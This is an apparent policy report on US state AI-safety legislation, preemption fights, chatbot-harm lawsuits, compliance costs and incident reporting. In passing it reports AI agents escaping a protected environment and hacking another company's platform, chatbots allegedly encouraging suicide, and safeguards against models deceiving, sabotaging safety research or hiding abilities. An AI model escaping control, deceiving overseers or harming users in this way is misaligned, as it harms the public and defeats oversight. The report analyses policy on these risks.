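CCIA described a second clause that would have given up much more, making the whole act "null and void" once Congress enacted a federal AI framework. A law that funded AI research and set standards for federal agencies, but required nothing of frontier developers, could have counted as such a framework. Tennessee's requirement for safety plans would then have ended with nothing to replace it. A safer clause would have ended each state duty only when an equivalent federal duty took effect.

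Neither clause was necessary to protect federal supremacy. If Congress expressly preempted Tennessee's law, federal law would override it regardless of its wording. The voiding clause would have mattered only if Congress legislated without preempting state laws, and Tennessee would then have given up powers that Congress had left it. Legislators may still have found the voiding clause useful because it let them present the bill as temporary.

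### The failed moratorium of 2025

Congress had its clearest chance to block state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when Republicans put a moratorium on them into a large budget bill. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a softer version, which would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

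The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Cruz had proposed the moratorium and voted to remove it only after the compromise collapsed. Still, Blackburn had a serious reason for withdrawing. She listed several technology bills that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states had acted instead.

A later attempt to add preemption to the yearly defence bill also failed. In Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon mocked Sacks for having "face-planted twice" on must-pass legislation. The executive order then revived the moratorium's use of broadband money to put pressure on states.

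### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most developed proposal to preempt the states, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

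This was a better offer to the states than the moratorium, because it came with federal safety duties and a shorter time limit. It would probably still have displaced much of SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the public-safety half of the combined bills. The child-protection half would have had a better chance of surviving, since it deals mainly with chatbots that companies already offer to the public. A court would have had to decide whether some duties, such as testing a model before putting it into a chatbot, survived.

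Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the compromise, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it preempted state laws so broadly that it would be harmful overall.

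In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which covered audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

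### Congress in December 2026

By early December, the leading federal bills no longer tried to override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which the paper calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

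Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act, wasn't a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it quickly, state laws would remain the main source of binding disclosure duties for some time.

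The White House had changed its approach too. Bullock traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, administration officials had mostly dismissed national security concerns about AI and focused on preempting state safety laws. By December, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The Utah bill, which the White House had called unfixable in February, no longer required an audit.

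Preemption could still return. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and the Great American AI Act still exists as a draft. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the act could conflict with new California proposals, one of which would let state officials suspend a model's training, use or release. Those proposals regulate AI development much more directly than the combined bills did, which gives Congress a stronger reason to decide whether states or the federal government should be in charge.

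## Would published safety plans make companies easier to sue?

Only Tennessee's attorney general could have enforced that state's combined bill, because it gave private parties no right to sue. NetChoice nevertheless told a state Senate committee in March 2026 that the bill would help families sue chatbot companies under existing law, by creating what it called a "de facto duty of care". Its argument has four steps:

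1. The bill defines a child safety risk in terms of intentional or reckless harm, which is the language of tort law, the body of law on compensation for injuries.
2. The bill makes a company write a detailed plan for preventing that harm and publish it.
3. After a child is hurt, the family's lawyers can use the plan to show what the company knew, what it promised and how it fell short.
4. The plan gives those lawyers a "ready-made standard of care", which the company itself wrote.

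NetChoice concluded that such a company "has effectively written the plaintiff's complaint for them". It conceded that the bill "does not create liability directly", but ended by warning of "a lucrative new cause of action". The concession is more accurate, because a cause of action is a legal ground for suing, and the family would still need an existing one, usually negligence or product liability.

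### What a family has to prove

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and so causes harm. The standard of care is the care a reasonable company would have taken in the same situation, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant met it. A published plan would help a plaintiff prove some parts of a negligence case much more than others.

| What the family must prove | How much a published plan would help |
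|---|---|
| The company owed the child a duty of care | Somewhat, because it shows that the company foresaw this kind of harm |
| The company failed to take reasonable care | A good deal, if the company broke its own plan |
| That failure caused the injury | Very little |
| The child suffered harm | Not at all |

According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A company that had published a plan for preventing self-harm among teenagers would find it harder to argue that it never foresaw such harm, though it could still deny knowing that a particular child was in danger.

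The published plan matters more than the bill's tort language, where NetChoice's argument begins. The bill's definition involves recklessness, which is worse than carelessness, so a family suing for negligence would have no reason to adopt it as the standard. The definition also describes the chatbot's behavior, while a negligence case is about the company's.

### How courts treat a company's own rules

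American courts often let jurors see a company's internal safety rules but generally don't treat those rules as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a woman slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store. The trial judge told jurors that breaches of Walmart's employee manual tended to show what the company recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may set stricter rules than the law requires, and the law shouldn't discourage it from doing so. Jurors could still consider the manual along with the other evidence.

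California, where the Raine family is suing OpenAI, has a similar rule. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the state's supreme court held that a police department's own driving rules were evidence of reasonable care but were not conclusive.

NetChoice's fourth step therefore goes too far. If a company promised to review every alarming conversation within an hour, one hour wouldn't become the legal standard. But jurors who learned that the company had taken three days might still hold the delay against it, whatever the judge told them about the standard.

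NetChoice could have made a stronger argument based on a doctrine called negligence per se. Under that doctrine, violating a safety statute can itself establish a lack of reasonable care, or at least create a presumption of it, if the statute is meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Walmart had violated only its own manual, but a chatbot company that failed to implement its plan would have violated Tennessee law, and a family could argue that the legislature passed that law to protect children from this kind of injury. A court might refuse to apply the doctrine, perhaps because the legislature had left enforcement to the attorney general. If the court did apply it, failing to implement the plan would hurt the company's defense far more than an ordinary breach of company policy.

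### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Families began suing chatbot companies before any of the combined bills existed. Megan Garcia brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Her claims against Character Technologies, its founders and Google included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

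The judge also accepted that Character.AI might be a product under product liability law. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, lists this first among the lessons of the case. Under strict product liability, a family can win by showing that a product was defective, even if its maker took reasonable care, so a broken safety plan would matter less. But other courts may not agree, because they have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes.

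*Garcia* left that question open. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the companies had also agreed "in principle" to settle several other suits. No jury had decided what reasonable care requires of a chatbot company.

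Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought.

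OpenAI's defence shows that a safety plan might do little to help a family prove causation. The company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited his own account of having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot. To rebut these arguments, the family needs the conversations and medical evidence far more than a document about how OpenAI tests its models.

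*Raine* has not produced a verdict. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15 after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that the conversations convinced him that life was suffering.

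Some of these families already rely on negligence per se, using laws that aren't specific to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight suits argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One also alleges manslaughter.

### What a published plan would add

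Once a case is under way, plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal policies, test results and emails through discovery, the process in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The families' lawyers expect to examine terabytes of data from OpenAI. But NetChoice is right that a published plan would be easier to use. Lawyers could read it before filing and write a more specific complaint, which is more likely to survive an early motion to dismiss. Publication would matter most for a company that had never written down its safety procedures, because plaintiffs would otherwise have no such document to request.

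Large companies already make public promises that opponents can use against them. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. One of the eight states was Nebraska, where the attorney general's office had supported the combined bill. The bill failed, but the state could still sue over what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

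These cases are about deception, so they don't show how a jury would use a safety plan in a negligence suit. But a company that defeats a disclosure bill can still be sued, as they show, over its other public claims about safety. A business that wants parents to trust its product would find it difficult to stop making such claims.

California's unfair competition law offers another way around the lack of a private right to sue. It covers "unlawful" business practices, and people who have lost money or property can sometimes use it to sue over violations of statutes that don't let them sue directly. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law, seeking a court order rather than damages. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in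 July in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Such a suit could cover catastrophic risk as well as child safety, although NetChoice's testimony on liability dealt only with chatbots.

### Would lawyers keep the plans vague?

If specific promises can become evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will want fewer of them. State fines already create some of this pressure, but lawsuits could create much more. Tennessee's bill capped fines for chatbot providers at $50,000 per violation, while a jury could award millions of dollars for a child's death. A lawyer might therefore replace "a trained reviewer reads every conversation that our system flags for suicide risk" with "we use a range of measures to support vulnerable users", which tells a parent almost nothing.

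Utah's HB 286 limits this by requiring a company to describe its measures "in detail", so the attorney general could seek a fine over a plan that consisted only of the second sentence. But the bill doesn't define "in detail", and a company could describe its committees and review meetings at length without saying which test results would make it change the chatbot.

The ban on misleading statements and omissions works against deception, such as claiming to have reviewers the company doesn't employ. It wouldn't do much about vague wording like "a range of measures", which is uninformative but probably true. The ban might even encourage such wording, since a vague statement is harder to prove false.

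Vagueness can also weaken a company's defense in court. A company accused of carelessness needs to show what care it took, and a detailed plan that it followed would be good evidence. NetChoice considered only how the plan would help the family. Removing every firm commitment would protect a company that expected to break its promises, but it would leave a careful company with less evidence to show the jury.

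### Should companies answer for what they promise?

Supporters can reply that the purpose of the bill is to hold companies to their word. Fiefia complained that OpenAI hadn't followed its own safety protocols in the Raine case. If a company promises to stop conversations about suicide methods, knows for months that the safeguard is failing and does nothing, it is hard to see why a grieving family shouldn't be able to show a jury that promise. The prospect of a lawsuit would also give the company a stronger reason to keep its promise than a $50,000 fine would.

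This reply is convincing about broken promises but less so about candour, where NetChoice has identified a real disadvantage. A company might keep every promise and admit in its plan that its safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations. If a child is then hurt in one, the family could use the admission to show that the company knew about the danger. A competitor that had never investigated long conversations would have made no such admission. Its failure to investigate could itself be negligent, but a family would have to discover and prove it.

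NetChoice (2026) raised a related objection to a clause preserving product liability suits in Illinois's SB 316, a bill on AI companions that would have let private parties sue. It argued that companies would get no reduction in liability for investing in safety and that nobody can foresee every output of a complex model. The first point has some merit under strict liability, but in a negligence case safety work is evidence of reasonable care. The second matters less than it seems, because negligence generally depends on whether a company should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact words its chatbot would produce.

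Utah's HB 286 contains a broader clause of this sort. The act's duties add to those under other laws, don't excuse anyone from them, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A family could still sue for negligence, and a company couldn't argue that following the act replaced its ordinary duty of care, though it could show the jury that it had followed its plan. The clause creates no new right to sue and doesn't specify how a court should treat the plan as evidence.

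### A clause to keep plans out of court

Legislators could answer NetChoice by barring private plaintiffs from using the plans as evidence. Congress did something similar for road-safety surveys. States must identify hazardous sites to receive certain federal highway money, and they feared that injured drivers would use the surveys against them. Federal law now keeps those surveys out of lawsuits for damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The court also held that the protection doesn't cover information an agency collected for other purposes.

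A similar clause for AI companies would remove one reason to write vague plans. Companies might admit more weaknesses, which would help competitors with the same problems, as well as regulators and researchers. The state could still fine a company for breaking its plan.

But a safety plan contains promises to the public, which a road survey doesn't. If plans were completely barred from evidence, parents could read a company's promise on its website before letting their child use the chatbot, but couldn't show it to a jury after the company broke it. A careful company might also be unable to use its own plan in its defence. The ban would only partly protect companies, because plaintiffs could still obtain internal documents through discovery. Extending the ban to those documents would be worse, since a company could keep damaging test results out of court by copying them into its plan.

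A narrower clause could let a family use a company's broken promises as evidence but not its frank descriptions of remaining risks. Similarly, courts already refuse to treat a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. Promises and descriptions would sometimes be hard to separate, because one sentence can both describe a weakness and promise to fix it.

The case for keeping documents out of private lawsuits is stronger for incident reports than for safety plans, though NetChoice barely mentioned the reports when it argued about liability. If a company explained to Tennessee why an event counted as a child safety incident, a family's lawyer could present the explanation as an admission of fault. Barring its use in private lawsuits would make companies less afraid to report, and the family could still use the chatbot's messages to the child as evidence.

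## What compliance costs, and who pays

Developers covered by these bills might face lawsuits, but they would certainly have to pay for writing safety plans and reporting incidents. The trade associations argue that this compliance cost would hurt small firms most. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026), a letter of 6 April to a state Senate committee, accepts that large technology companies can absorb the expense but argues that startups, small businesses and mid-sized employers can't. This is mostly wrong about startups and small businesses, because the bill's thresholds exempted nearly all of them. The objection is stronger for mid-sized chatbot companies and for any company that must track slightly different laws in several states.

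### Which bill were the opponents describing?

While opponents were writing about Tennessee's bill, the House narrowed it. The House adopted three amendments on 16 April, and the third rewrote the bill to cover only chatbots and children, according to the State of Tennessee's summary. The version the House passed 94–0 did not require public safety plans or critical incident reports, and it had no fines for frontier developers.

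A Senate committee had already voted 6 to 3 to narrow the bill in the same way, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar*, an AI-written summary dated 7 April 2026. The summary reports that the sponsor said the White House had suggested a narrower bill.

NetChoice sent its two letters on 23 March and 6 April, before the reported change in the Senate. CCIA wrote to the House on 10 April and CCAGW on 13 April, when the House version still contained the catastrophic-risk duties. All four letters addressed provisions that were in the bill at the time, but their claims about the burden on frontier developers don't apply to the version that passed the House.

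The size limits for chatbot companies, by contrast, seem to have been in the bill from the start. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171*, which summarises the bill with its original starting date, already includes the minimums of $25 million in yearly revenue and one million monthly users. NetChoice acknowledged these limits in its March testimony, complaining that the duties fell only on chatbot operators "above a defined revenue and user threshold". It still warned about a startup with a dozen employees in its April letter two weeks later.

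### Who would have had to comply?

The first three companies in the table are NetChoice's examples. The other two are hypothetical companies that the bill was more clearly meant to cover.

| Company | Duties under the March bill | Duties under the bill the House passed | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville health startup, 12 staff, $3m in funding | None | None | A wealthy parent company and a million users |
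| Tutoring company, 40 staff | None, unless it passes both size tests | The same | Its revenue and number of users |
| Knoxville accountant who uses a large provider's AI | None | None | Nothing realistic |
| Companion app, $30m in revenue, 2m monthly users | Child safety plan, summaries and incident reports, though the plan might have no risks to cover | Child safety plan, summaries and incident reports | Who trained the model |
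| Frontier developer, $2bn in revenue, popular chatbot | Both plans, both sets of summaries, all reports | Child-safety duties only | Whether minors are likely to use the chatbot |

NetChoice claimed that the health startup would have to hire outside auditors and write catastrophic risk assessments. But only large frontier developers had to assess catastrophic risk, and $3 million wouldn't pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. The bill also didn't require anyone to hire an auditor. According to Legilist, a company's plan only had to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks.

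The missing figure is the revenue of the startup's affiliates. If a hospital chain controlled the startup, the chain's revenue would count, and the startup could reach the $25 million threshold even if it had no sales of its own. It would still need a million monthly users and a product that children were likely to use.

NetChoice thought the startup's rational response would be to move to Texas. Moving wouldn't help even a company that the bill did cover, because the duties apply to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available in Tennessee, wherever they are based.

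NetChoice didn't give the tutoring company's revenue or number of users. With 40 employees, it would need $625,000 in revenue per employee to reach $25 million. That is possible for a very successful app or a small subsidiary of a large publisher. The user threshold is easier to reach than it first appears, because an amendment specified that monthly users are counted worldwide.

If the company did pass both tests, it would have to explain how it keeps its chatbot from harming children. That is reasonable to ask of a company whose tutor talks to a million people a month, many of them schoolchildren. NetChoice would be right that the company posed no plausible catastrophic risk, but the company would have no duties concerning that risk.

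A business that only uses AI, such as an accountant's practice, has no duties under either version of the bill. NetChoice worried that a large provider might switch off features in Tennessee, leaving the accountant without a tool.

NetChoice had its best case for companies that run companion apps. The March text's wording about who operates the chatbot might have left an app that rented its model with no risks to plan for. The House's rewrite dropped that wording, which made the companies' duties clearer. An app running on a rented frontier model would now have to assess its risks. The definition of a risk would still not cover an app that had trained its own smaller model, though the app would have to report incidents.

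The House also made compliance cheaper for companies that rent their models from other developers. A provider wouldn't have to publish a new assessment when an unaffiliated company modified the model, so a companion app could accept its supplier's updates without testing each one. That saves money, but a supplier's update can still change how a chatbot talks to a 14-year-old.

The frontier developer would have had every duty under the March bill. The House's version would have given it the same duties as the companion app, with the same maximum fine of $50,000 per violation. A developer that sold its models only to other businesses would have had no duties.

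### What would compliance cost?

None of the four letters gives a dollar figure for compliance. NetChoice came closest, predicting that the health startup would face an extra year of "compliance barriers", but it didn't explain how it arrived at that estimate.

A rough calculation partly supports its argument. Suppose writing the plan, summarising the tests and reporting incidents took one full-time employee who cost $200,000 a year. That would be about 0.7% of revenue for the companion app and 0.01% for the frontier developer. The developer might need more people because it releases more models, but probably not 70 times as many. Fixed costs do fall harder on smaller companies, and the smallest companies the bill covered would have noticed this one. But it would hardly have threatened their survival unless they also had to do a lot of new testing.

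The thresholds also create a sudden jump in duties. A chatbot company whose revenue grew from $24 million to $25 million would take on all those duties at once. Illinois's law softens a similar jump by giving a company 90 days to hire an auditor after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer. Tennessee could have added a grace period without exempting anyone permanently.

For the largest developers, the most expensive new requirement is probably Illinois's yearly audit. Latham & Watkins notes that the requirement doesn't start until January 2028, so nobody knows yet what an audit will cost. Even a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that needs one.

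These developers also do much of the other work already. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with voluntary commitments that 20 companies signed in Seoul in 2024. Under all of them, developers write a safety framework, publish at least some of it, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. The report also cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' published frameworks largely match the EU code. A developer that sells in Europe would therefore already have most of a state safety plan written. The developer of a companion app sold only in the United States wouldn't get that saving.

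### Who pays for the state's work?

Governments have to read the reports and investigate violations. The Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note* (2026) estimates this kind of cost for a different measure, the People's AI Act, which would have the state's attorney general enforce rules on chatbots. The state's Department of Justice asked for two new posts, which would cost $256,243 in the first year and about $1.3 million over five years. That is a modest request, even though an agency has some reason to overstate the staff it needs. Two posts might also be too few to check a frontier developer's claims, which takes technical expertise that most lawyers don't have.

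New York and Illinois require each large frontier developer to pay a "pro rata" share of the state's cost of running the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that California's law has no such charge, so taxpayers there cover the cost. Neither New York State Senate's *S. 8828* nor Illinois's act specifies whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If New York's office cost $3 million a year and 12 developers split it equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, or 0.05% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

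Small businesses pay nothing under this arrangement. A state that wanted to answer NetChoice could adopt the same charge for its frontier rules, which would also give it more money for technical staff.

### Will fixed thresholds catch more companies over time?

A threshold of 10^26 operations stays the same while computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, and many more companies could afford it.

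The revenue test protects startups from most of the compliance costs. A startup that trained a frontier model for $12.5 million would not have to write a plan or hire an auditor until its yearly revenue exceeded $500 million. Until then, the enacted laws would mainly require it to report critical incidents, avoid false statements, and publish a few basic facts about each model.

Inflation would gradually have extended Tennessee's chatbot rules to smaller companies. At 3% a year, the $25 million threshold would be worth about $18.6 million in today's money after ten years. Legislators could fix this by linking the threshold to prices.

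It is hard to tell which companies a compute threshold covers now. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). CSIS therefore concluded that California's law would in practice cover two developers, xAI and OpenAI. Akerman estimates about a dozen companies. Epoch's list is almost certainly too short, since developers rarely publish how much computing they used. The companies themselves know, so the uncertainty is a bigger problem for the public and regulators than for those who have to comply.

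The EU sets its threshold for the strictest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and officials can add a smaller model if they consider it dangerous enough. Epoch listed around 15 models between the two thresholds. The American laws are therefore less burdensome for most developers that sell in both the US and the EU.

### Is there a patchwork of state laws?

Lawyers describe the same three frontier laws differently. Levi and colleagues wrote that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that California, New York and Illinois had created "what is essentially a national framework". Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that Illinois's law bars local governments from regulating frontier models, so Chicago can't add its own rule.

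NetChoice made the patchwork of state laws look larger by counting laws on other subjects. Its March letter listed Colorado's rules for high-risk systems and Texas's bans on certain uses of AI alongside California's transparency requirements. A company may well have to follow all of them, but a law about hiring software, for example, doesn't make a safety plan harder to write.

The better way to test the claim is to follow one incident through the rules. Suppose that California's, New York's and Illinois's laws and Tennessee's March bill are all in force:

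1. On 1 March, a large developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of a frontier model.
2. At 9 a.m. on 20 March, it learns enough to reasonably believe that the thief used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient died as a result.
3. On 25 March, it confirms this.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Tennessee (March bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must it report the theft alone? | No | No | No | Yes |
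| What starts the deadline | Discovering a definite incident | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Discovering the theft |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Report due | 9 April | 9 a.m. on 23 March | 9 a.m. on 23 March | 16 March |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The attorney general |

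Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the difference between a definite incident and a reasonable belief as one of the points New York's legislators won back from the governor. In this example, the difference gives the developer 17 more days in California.

None of these rules conflict. The company could write one report by 23 March, send it to every office in the first three states, and correct it later, which New York and Illinois expressly allow. Those three states' forms all require the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. If other patients were still in danger on 20 March, all four sets of rules would require the company to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, and one call to the FBI would probably satisfy them all.

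So the extra paperwork for this incident is small. Most of the cost comes earlier, when lawyers have to learn what each state requires. CSIS's comparison lists Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but the text the Illinois General Assembly passed sets it at 72 hours. A company could make the same mistake as these specialists and be fined up to $1 million for a late report.

Tennessee would have added the most work where its bill differed from the other three states' laws. Under the March version, Tennessee would have been the only state to learn of the theft before anyone died. Under the version that the House passed, the developer wouldn't have had to tell Tennessee about the theft or the death, but it would have had to report harm to children, which the three frontier laws don't cover. The patchwork argument is therefore weak against bills that copy California's law. It is stronger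 against bills that add requirements, but those additions are also the main reason to pass another bill.

### Could one federal report replace them?

A company can't satisfy one of these states by reporting to another. A federal report could replace most of the state ones if Congress or a federal agency created a suitable system, but each state has set its own conditions:

- California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.
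- New York's office can do the same, but the company must send it a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal officials.
- Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.
- Tennessee's bill would have let state officials choose an equivalent federal standard, and the House kept this option for child safety incidents.

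A federal law that required incident reports but no audits could have ended separate reporting in California and Tennessee, let developers send New York a copy of their federal report, and changed nothing in Illinois.

Officials in California, New York and Illinois each design their own reporting forms, so they could reduce companies' paperwork by agreeing on a common one, without waiting for Congress. The states' requirements could also diverge further. According to MultiState, New York's financial regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and if it used that power often, developers would have a much better reason to complain about a patchwork of state rules.

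### Would companies withdraw from a state?

Schatz predicted on behalf of CCAGW that many AI companies would abandon Tennessee, but he didn't name any. NetChoice named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, but said only that they might disable features in the state to avoid counting as large chatbot providers.

OpenAI couldn't avoid the Tennessee bill's requirements by disabling ChatGPT features such as its image generator. A company is a large chatbot provider if it offers a covered chatbot in Tennessee and passes the revenue test, and the chatbot's users count wherever they live. To avoid the requirements, OpenAI would have to remove ChatGPT from Tennessee or make it unlikely that minors would use it.

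Companies sometimes leave a state over a law. Pornhub blocked visitors from Utah in May 2023 rather than verify their ages. But age checks change a website for every visitor and may drive many away, whereas most users would never notice a safety plan posted on a company's website. Leaving Tennessee would also cost a provider all its revenue there, while staying would mean some extra staff time and a risk of $50,000 fines.

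California's SB 53 had applied for about three months when NetChoice wrote its two letters, and neither letter cited a company that had withdrawn a model from the state. Two of the developers on NetChoice's list, Anthropic and OpenAI, later supported a stricter law in Illinois. Tennessee is a much smaller market than California, though, so a company would lose less by leaving, and a threat to leave is somewhat more believable there.

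More likely, some companies would shut out teenagers and keep serving adults. For a companion app with few users under 18, checking ages might cost less than assessing its chatbot's effect on children. Some parents would be glad of that. But if tutoring services did the same, students would lose something useful, and NetChoice reasonably warned that students in poorer districts would have the fewest alternatives.

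## Whether published plans and incident reports make AI safer

Compliance costs are easier to justify if safety plans and incident reports prevent some harm. California is the best place to look for evidence, since its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law's first year brought two public accusations against OpenAI and several proposals for stricter rules, but very little data on whether developers became more careful.

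### SB 53's first year

California hasn't published the number of critical safety incidents that developers have reported. The state's Office of Emergency Services will issue its first summary in 2027. Johnson (2025) points out that the summary will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models posed a threat. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, the definition of an incident was too narrow, or companies failed to report incidents.

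In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That seems too pessimistic if she meant whether companies have published their safety frameworks. Anthropic released a framework written for the law in December 2025, before it took effect, and OpenAI's framework is specific enough for outsiders to accuse the company of breaking it. Her doubt is more reasonable if she meant whether companies follow their frameworks, which is probably harder to tell because the state has no routine way to check.

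The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the accusations against OpenAI. The first, in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods.

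In September the group complained that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be much easier to settle than the February dispute, which depends on how to read a sentence OpenAI wrote, because it only requires checking whether OpenAI published the assessments.

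California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into OpenAI, but it concerns a hacking incident in the summer.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but says California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. It also treats some basic questions as open, such as which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the California Report that inspired the law, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the law's gaps.

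### How good are the published frameworks?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that all the policies it studied contained capability thresholds, tests and safeguards like those SB 53 requires companies to describe.

A framework can have the right headings and still be weak. In late 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

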